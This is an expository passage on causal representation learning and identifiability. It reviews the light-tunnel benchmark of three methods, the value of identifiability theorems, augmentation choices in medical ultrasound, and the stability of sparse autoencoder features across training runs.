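Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families. Contrastive CRL (Buchholz and colleagues, 2023) learns by comparing environments in which an intervention has shifted one factor. CITRIS (Lippe and colleagues, 2022) learns from a sequence of images and a record of which factor, if any, an intervention changed at each step. The third was the multi-view method of Yao and colleagues. The table gives the results for Contrastive CRL and CITRIS, averaged over five training runs.

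| Method and measure | Better | Real data | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL, MCC | Higher | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive CRL, errors in causal graph | Lower | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS, $R^2$ for the intended factor | Higher | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS, highest $R^2$ for an unintended factor | Lower | 0.620 | 0.636 |

Contrastive CRL received 10,000 images from each of six environments, one without interventions and five with an intervention on a different input. It did fairly well on the simulator's images and poorly on the photographs, where each training run also produced a very different causal graph. On average, it misplaced nearly four links with the photographs and one with the simulator's images. The researchers gave each estimated graph the correct number of links, which improved the results somewhat but which nobody would know in practice.

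CITRIS was trained on a sequence of 80,000 steps in which the inputs influenced each other over time. For example, green moved towards the previous value of red, and blue towards the previous value of green. CITRIS assigns a group of its coordinates to each input, but these groups predicted their own inputs poorly, and at least one predicted a different input much better than its own. The scores were almost as bad on the simulator's data.

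For the multi-view method, Gamella and colleagues divided the measurements into four views. The first is the image, which depends on all five inputs. The second combines the current and the first two pairs of light readings, which depend only on the colours. The other two are the angle sensors, each of which depends on one polariser. The method should therefore recover the colours from the image and the light readings, and each angle from the image and the matching sensor.

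The method recovered the colours reasonably well, with typical scores of about 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.9 for blue, even though different colour settings can give similar light readings, which violates its assumption of invertible mixing. Gamella and colleagues count the result as a success. However, the second polariser's angle, which should have been style, scored about 0.6, nearly as high as green. The angle and the colours were causally related, so this score doesn't show whether the representation contained the angle. Regressing the angle on the true colours would provide a baseline, and T-MEX could test for the angle directly.

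The method did much worse on the angles. These should have been easier, because each angle sensor's reading is almost linear in the angle. The scores were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, but they are averages over the two encoders in each pair, and only the sensor's encoder had learned the angle. Results were similar on the simulator's data.

### Assumptions, training and tuning

The three failures seem to have different causes. Contrastive CRL probably failed because its theorem and code wrongly assume noise-free mixing. The method relies on detecting differences between environments, and its performance collapsed when Gamella and colleagues replaced the simulator with the real tunnel. They suggest that noise makes those differences hard to detect.

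The simulator also smooths out fine detail in the reflections that reveal the polariser angles. If anything, this should make the simulated images harder to decode, so noise remains the better explanation. Averaging many photographs taken at the same settings would remove most of the noise and keep the reflections. If Contrastive CRL succeeded on the averaged images, that would show that noise caused its failure on the individual photographs.

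The multi-view method recovers the angles poorly, and the cause seems to be its training. When Gamella and colleagues trained the same image encoder with the correct angles as labels, it reached an $R^2$ of 0.993, so the photographs contain enough information to determine the angles, and the encoder can extract it.

The method used the Barlow Twins loss. The loophole of encoding one factor in several outputs does not apply here, because the image and an angle sensor share only one factor and the researchers set the number of outputs to align to one. With one output, an image encoder that had learned the angle would have come very close to the minimum loss.

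Training must therefore have missed a much better solution, unless it overfitted the training images. One could test this by starting the multi-view training from the weights of the encoder trained with labels. If the encoder kept the angles, the objective would be sound, and the difficulty would be reaching the solution from random weights.

The cause of CITRIS's failure is still unknown. Noise can't be the main reason, since the method also failed on the simulator's data. In the original experiments, Lippe and colleagues used the true factors to choose the best version of the model during training. Gamella and colleagues did not, because practitioners would not have those factors. They found no sign that the difference affected the final scores. They propose a simpler test in which only the three colours vary.

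Poor tuning probably doesn't explain any of the three failures. Gamella and colleagues tried 54 combinations of settings for Contrastive CRL, 27 for the multi-view method and 18 for CITRIS. No combination raised Contrastive CRL's recovery score above 0.36 or CITRIS's $R^2$ for the intended factors above 0.20. They conclude that the methods are not particularly sensitive to these settings. The multi-view method was more sensitive than the other two, with a score for red that ranged from 0.46 to 0.81, but the settings that helped with red did not solve the problem with the angles.

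Other practical choices mattered more. Gamella and colleagues report that pre-processing, network design and training procedures had drastic effects on some methods. Contrastive CRL, for example, failed whenever the noise in the causal model had a nonzero mean. An encoder could in principle subtract a constant shift, so the failure looks like a weakness of the implementation. The researchers could not test every network design or rule out that more data would help.

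To rule out simple mistakes, they used the original code where possible, consulted the developers of two of the methods, and first checked each method on synthetic data like that in the original papers. But they could test only methods whose code was public or available on request, so the three methods may not represent their families well.

### Replies and later benchmarks

In the conference abstract, Gamella and colleagues described the tunnel as a system "where these methods are expected to work" and wrote that all three fail to recover the factors. They later corrected the paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello, one of the developers of the multi-view method, and others. They clarified that different inputs do produce different images and fixed an incorrect statement about $R^2$. In the revised abstract, they claim only that the tunnel satisfies the "basic problem setup" of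 CRL and that the methods fail to recover the factors "consistently". This wording is fairer, given the violated assumptions and the multi-view method's partial success with colours.

Gamella and colleagues argue that only failure in the tunnel is informative, because a method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on more complex ones, whereas success might not carry over. Even failure may not carry over, because the individual polariser angles have only a faint effect on the image, and a method that misses them might still recover factors that are easier to see.

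No published method appears to have recovered all five inputs from the photographs since then. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same dataset to predict how the red LED setting affects a light sensor behind the polarisers, given the green and blue settings. Its model receives the colour settings directly, so its results don't show whether they can be recovered from images.

Newer benchmarks are much larger but rely on simulation. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos from 24 simulated scenes, including people in rooms, physics experiments, robots and traffic. The number of latent factors ranges from 3 to 129, compared with 10 or 11 in the teapot datasets and 5 in the tunnel. Some factors are continuous, such as speed and mass, and others are categorical, such as object type. Researchers can configure the scenes to satisfy or violate a method's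 assumptions.

Chen and colleagues tested several CRL methods and found them still difficult to apply, particularly to complex images. As in the tunnel, the images themselves do not seem to be the obstacle. *Causality meets reality*, an article from MBZUAI, the university where several of the researchers work, reports that an encoder trained on the correct latents was nearly perfect on three of the physics scenes.

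The benchmark's main measures are MCC and regression scores. Dependence between factors can inflate these scores, and many of the benchmark's factors are causally related. Its images also come from rendering software, so they lack the sensor noise that probably made Contrastive CRL fail. A method could do well on all 24 scenes and still fail on photographs from the tunnel.

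## What a guarantee adds to trust in a representation

A theorem whose premises hold only roughly guarantees nothing about a particular encoder unless it comes with an error bound. It can still help diagnose a failure. If a test shows that the encoder has not recovered the factors, at least one premise must be false, so the user knows which assumptions to examine. Impossibility results still hold when an assumption is relaxed. Relaxing it enlarges the set of models that could have produced the data. If two models in the original set produce the same data from different latents, both remain in the larger set, and the data still cannot distinguish them. A guarantee may fail in the larger set because the added models can introduce new ambiguities.

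Researchers disagree about how much more than this a theorem is worth.

### Theorems as guides to design

A theorem that does not hold exactly in practice can still help a designer decide what to change and predict the result. Under the content-style theorem, for instance, the way views are paired determines what the encoder keeps. In the experiments on rendered scenes, the theorem mostly predicted which factors the encoder would discard, even though the pairs matched imperfectly. It was much worse at predicting which factors the encoder would keep. Encoders trained on small crops lost the object's shape, which cropping was not supposed to change.

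Theory can also expose an unnoticed assumption. Reizinger and colleagues give the example of SimCLR, which its developers designed without any identifiability theory. The later proof for contrastive learning on a sphere showed that such training implicitly assumes that all factors change equally between views, which is unrealistic for heavy crops. AnInfoNCE relaxes that assumption but lowered classification accuracy on photographs, so following the theory helps only users who want what the theorem guarantees.

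### Starting from experiments

Reizinger and colleagues set a stricter standard. They write that "Identifiability guarantees are not valuable per se" and matter only if they describe experimental findings or help develop theories that explain them. Theorists should therefore choose a model of the data for its realism as well as its identifiability, and practitioners should ask what model of the data their training task implies. The table summarizes their comparison of theory and practice on twelve problems.

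| Problem | Theory | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentations | Describes changes to latents, not to pixels | Their role is understood |
| Finite data | Almost no finite-sample analysis | Scaling laws show the effect of dataset size |
| Data diversity | Well defined | Sometimes confused with dataset size |
| Training time and loss saturation | Some results for linear models, not tied to identifiability | Convergence speeds differ for unclear reasons |
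| Architecture and initialisation | Results missing or unrealistic | Well understood |
| Collapse (some latents go missing) | Defines which latents are lost | Some remedies may help |
| Projector (inner layers work better than the last) | No explicit result | Remedies only reduce the problem |
| New combinations of familiar parts | Some guarantees exist | Methods struggle |
| Non-contrastive training | Guarantees mostly missing | Representations resemble contrastive ones |
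| Evaluation | Specifies which latents a model learns | Mostly benchmarks, often without clear principles |

Theory is behind practice on architecture but ahead of it on evaluation. As Reizinger and colleagues point out, testing an encoder on ImageNet classification can refute only claims about factors that matter for classification. Their entry on augmentations seems to overrate practice, however, since two teams got very different shape accuracies with similar colour changes and neither tested why.

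"Singular Identifiability Theory" is a proposed broader theory of identifiability, named after singular learning theory, which extended learning theory to peculiarities of neural networks. It would cover training dynamics, finite samples and batches, and the effects of architecture, initialisation and optimisers. It is still a research programme without theorems of its own, so it offers users no new guarantee. Starting from practice also carries a risk, because a theory fitted to known results may explain all of them without predicting new ones. Predictions made before an experiment are therefore better evidence for the theory than explanations of past results.

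### More data and more computing power

Many practitioners would rather invest in scale. Larger models, more data and empirical tricks have driven most recent progress, while theoretical results have seldom carried over to realistic systems. *DINO-MX* (2025) cites evidence that scale can make up for missing handcrafted augmentations. If that holds generally, users can worry less about choosing augmentations that preserve the right content.

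Reizinger and colleagues reply that developers have already collected most of the internet's data and that scaling is close to its limits. This argument was weak, resting mainly on impressions from a 2024 workshop, and AI models have improved enormously since. They make a better argument from experiments in which a larger dataset seemed to help a model generalise to unfamiliar images only because the training data now included similar ones.

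Identifiability theory shows that more images of the same kind cannot distinguish between two models that generate the same images. A larger dataset can help if it also adds new kinds of variation, such as different cameras or lighting, but one cannot tell whether it does from the number of images alone.

A guarantee therefore adds little for someone who needs accurate predictions on familiar kinds of input and can test those predictions, but it matters more to someone who needs to know what a coordinate of the representation means.

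### When the theorem itself is wrong

*Desiderata for Representation Learning*, a 2021 preprint by Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan, stated a theorem about representations with "independent support", in which any value of one coordinate can occur with any values of the others, even if some combinations are rare. According to the theorem, if two continuous, bounded representations contain the same information and both have independent support, each coordinate of one is an invertible function of a single coordinate of the other. Such a result would have allowed disentanglement from unlabelled, independent samples.

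Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, gave a counterexample adapted from nonlinear ICA. Take two latents that are uniform on the square from −1 to 1. Leave every point farther than $c$ from the centre where it is, and rotate every other point $z$ by the angle

$$a(\|z\| - c).$$

With $c = 0.9$ and $a = 3.6$, the point $(0.4, 0)$ on the first axis turns by 1.8 radians and lands at $(-0.09, -0.39)$, close to the second axis. Points at distance 0.9 from the origin do not move, so the map has no jump there. The opposite rotation undoes the map, so no information is lost. The new latents fill the same square and therefore have independent support. All the premises hold, but each new coordinate depends on both old ones.

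In February 2022, Wang and Jordan tried to address the problem by adding an assumption that restricts how two alternative representations may relate. Ghosh and colleagues write that it is unclear what this assumption means for the process that generates the data, or how far anyone could test it.

Readers can test any new theorem against known constructions like this one. A construction that satisfies the premises but not the conclusion refutes the theorem, though failing to find one does not prove the theorem.

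Mistakes in published papers are common. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from leading machine learning venues. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, 54% of them in mathematics or formulas. People reviewed 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263. Most were minor, and the mathematical category includes typing errors, so the study does not measure how often theorems are false. The findings are still a good reason to check a proof before relying on it. A computer-checked proof would show that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises fit a hospital's images.

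### Medical images

In medical imaging, the choice of augmentations implicitly determines which findings count as content. *The Efficacy of Semantics-Preserving Transformations in Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Ultrasound* (VanBerlo, Hoey and colleagues, 2025) compares three sets of augmentations on lung scans. The standard set includes crops and colour changes. The specialised set has twelve augmentations that imitate changes such as a different probe shape and are meant to preserve clinical meaning. The hybrid set combines the four most useful augmentations from the other two. The table gives the AUROC of linear classifiers for a four-way diagnosis and two findings, B-lines (streaks that indicate fluid or thickening in the lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

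| Augmentations | B-lines | Pleural effusion | Diagnosis, including COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.970 | 0.881 | 0.784 |
| Specialised | 0.953 | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| Hybrid | 0.971 | 0.886 | 0.713 |

The specialised set was best for diagnosis and worst for the two findings. The diagnosis scores are uncertain because that dataset has only 242 videos, but the specialised set also came first when the researchers trained the encoders on a different collection. VanBerlo and colleagues suggest that diagnosis requires the whole image, whereas crops help an encoder recognise local patterns at any size.

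The content-style theorem would have been a poor guide here. A crop can keep a B-line in one view and cut it out of the other, so the B-line counts as style under the theorem. Yet leaving crops out of the standard set of augmentations lowered the AUROC for B-lines from 0.978 to 0.864 in cross-validation. Crops may help by removing shortcuts. The classifiers also used an inner layer, which the theorem does not cover.

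An ultrasound expert on the team judged whether pairs of augmented images gave the same clinical impression. The expert said they did for 58% of the 50 standard pairs and 70% of the 50 specialised pairs, a difference of only six pairs. Even the specialised augmentations, which were designed to preserve clinical meaning, failed to do so in 30% of cases, in this expert's view.

Wei and Yuan (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Invariance in Contrastive Learning*, address the problem by relaxing alignment. Their encoder gives each scan a mean and a variance for every coordinate, and a difference between two means adds less to the loss when the variances are large. For example, a difference of 1 adds 0.5 when both variances are 1, but only 0.125 when both are 4. They report better segmentation and classification of CT and MRI scans. However, nothing in the loss identifies which differences are clinically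 important, so it can relax alignment for a scanner artefact as easily as for a tumour.

Some developers avoid risky augmentations. The tissue-slide model in *TAP-Path* (2026), for example, is trained without strong colour changes because a stain's appearance can carry diagnostic information. Such care is not yet routine. *DINO-MX* notes that most studies of pretrained medical models offer little evidence on how different augmentations perform. A hospital should therefore test an encoder separately on each finding that matters, even if its average score is good.

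### Scientific measurement

A repeatable error is especially dangerous when scientists use a learned coordinate as a measurement. The earlier autoencoder learned $0.85p + 1.38q$, a mixture of position $p$ and hue $q$, in every run. Suppose a researcher reads this output as hue, and a treatment moves the object by one standard deviation without changing its colour. The output shifts by 0.52 of its standard deviation, so the researcher reports an effect on hue that does not exist, and a larger sample makes the false effect look more certain.

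Reizinger and colleagues list uses of identifiable methods in neuroimaging, genomics, structural biology and climate science. These uses show that scientists find the methods helpful, but not that the recovered factors are correct. Better predictions on new data, such as those made from microscope images after ICA, do not show that the factors are correct either.

The assumptions may also fail to match the experiment. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) discusses an ecological dataset with several views and some interventions, to which neither existing multi-view methods nor interventional ones applied directly. The paper shows that 31 published identifiability results are special cases of one principle, in which some property of the latents stays the same across known groups of data. The property is a latent's exact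 value in multi-view learning, but may be only its distribution when there are interventions. This makes the theory easier to use, because a scientist can ask which property an experiment holds fixed, although with few exceptions the scientist must know the answer in advance.

### Concepts inside language models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding concepts in the internal activations of a language model. It approximates each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary,

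$$x \approx Dz,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the directions, often called features, and the code $z$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries. Researchers inspect the texts that activate a direction, label it with a concept, and sometimes change its strength to steer the model. If another training run finds different directions, the labels partly reflect the random seed.

Early results were discouraging. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 directions, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their directions. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reported an average similarity of 0.80 between matched directions in TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest entries of each code. The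 two figures are compatible because the first is a share of matching directions and the second is an average similarity. However, Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than an older type, while Song and colleagues found the reverse in simulations.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a direction had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Many directions recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. These unstable directions were active less often and mattered little for reconstruction, but together they spanned similar subspaces in different runs. This resembles block-identifiability, which fixes a group of latents but not the axes within it.

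Song and colleagues explain stability with a classical theorem. It assumes that no two codes with at most $k$ nonzero entries produce the same activation, and that the SAE reconstructs the data exactly. The data then determine the dictionary up to order and scale, provided they contain a suitable set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples, where $m$ is the number of directions. The theorem shows why sparsity helps, but for 4,096 directions and $k = 40$ its condition requires more than $10^{190}$ examples, which is more than any real dataset could contain.

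Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that a perfectly stable dictionary does not ensure stable codes. For example, with the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$, the activation $(1, 1)$ is either the sum of the first two or about 1.41 times the third. Two SAEs with this dictionary could therefore assign different concepts to the same text.

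Their main theorem guarantees that every run learns nearly the same dictionary and codes if three conditions hold. Reconstruction error must be small for almost every input. All the directions used by any two observed codes must be nearly perpendicular to one another. The directions must also occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. Researchers can estimate how far a trained SAE departs from the second condition and penalise that departure during training. The table shows the results for Pythia-160M, with 4,096 directions and $k = 40$. Each variant adds one change to the previous one.

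| Variant | Reconstruction error | Departure from perpendicular | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Allows negative entries | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Adds the penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Adds a multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Code overlap is the number of active directions that two runs share, divided by the number active in either. An overlap of 0.40 means about 23 of each run's 40 active directions match. The penalty brought the SAE closer to the theorem's condition but made its codes less stable. On an image model, the penalty made codes more stable. The multi-step encoder gave almost identical codes across runs on one kind of synthetic data, but the least stable codes on Pythia. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the remaining obstacle.

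In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer the kind of theory that Reizinger and colleagues ask for. They assume that each activation is a sparse sum of fixed "atomic" features, and prove that an SAE too small to hold them all still recovers the most common ones. Larger SAEs should therefore keep many of the directions that smaller ones find. In two models that turn text into vectors, about 70% of the directions in SAEs of size 4,096 had matches in every larger SAE, up to size 131,072. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the share was at most 15%.

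The experiment found nearly 3,000 persistent directions, far more than the theorem guarantees. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $1/i^2$, the theorem guarantees recovery of a number of features proportional to $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the size of the SAE. For an SAE of size 4,096, that number is 64 times an unknown constant.

Persistent directions are not necessarily the true ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most common features, so users have the least reason to trust an SAE when they are looking for a rare concept.

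### Checks that need no true labels

Users can test a representation in several ways without knowing its true factors.

| Check | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with other seeds and compare, allowing for the stated ambiguity | At least one run has missed the true factors | Every run may make the same error |
| Retrain on other data | The representation depends on the sample | All the datasets may share a bias |
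| Compare scores with those of a partly random model | The score is not evidence of learning | Learned features may still mix factors |
| Run the whole procedure on simulated data with known factors | The method fails even in a controlled setting | Real data may violate premises that the simulation satisfies |
| Measure a premise, such as reconstruction error | The guarantee does not apply as stated | Other premises may be false |
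| Change the input in a known way | The encoder ignores a factor it should record, or records one it should ignore | It may mishandle factors that nobody changed |

A few extra runs are enough to screen out the least stable SAE features. A feature that reappears in 5% of runs has about a 0.01% chance of appearing in all of three extra runs, compared with 86% for one that reappears in 95% of runs. Users should compare the codes as well as the directions across runs. Before discarding unstable directions, they should also check whether those directions span the same subspace in each run, since they may be meaningful as a group even if no single one is.

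How a trained SAE compares with a random control depends on whether the control randomises the SAE or the language model. Korznikov and colleagues kept parts of an SAE at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. For targeted edits to the model's behaviour, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. One of these controls could still adjust its directions somewhat, so it was not purely random. *SAEBench* (2025) instead compared SAEs trained on a real language model with SAEs trained on a model with random weights. The SAEs trained on the real model did clearly better on most tests that use labelled concepts. The two results are compatible because a score can depend on what the language model has learned without depending much on which directions the SAE has learned.

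The most direct check is to change the input, though this requires some control over the data. One can photograph an object, move it by a known distance and photograph it again. If the encoder is supposed to ignore position, its two outputs should differ much less than outputs for unrelated images typically do. An encoder that is supposed to record position should respond consistently to the movement, wherever the object starts. Editing the picture on a computer is easier but less informative, because brightening every pixel doesn't have the same effect as turning up a lamp. A coordinate that responds to movement may also respond to other changes, so the user has to vary the lighting and the object as well.
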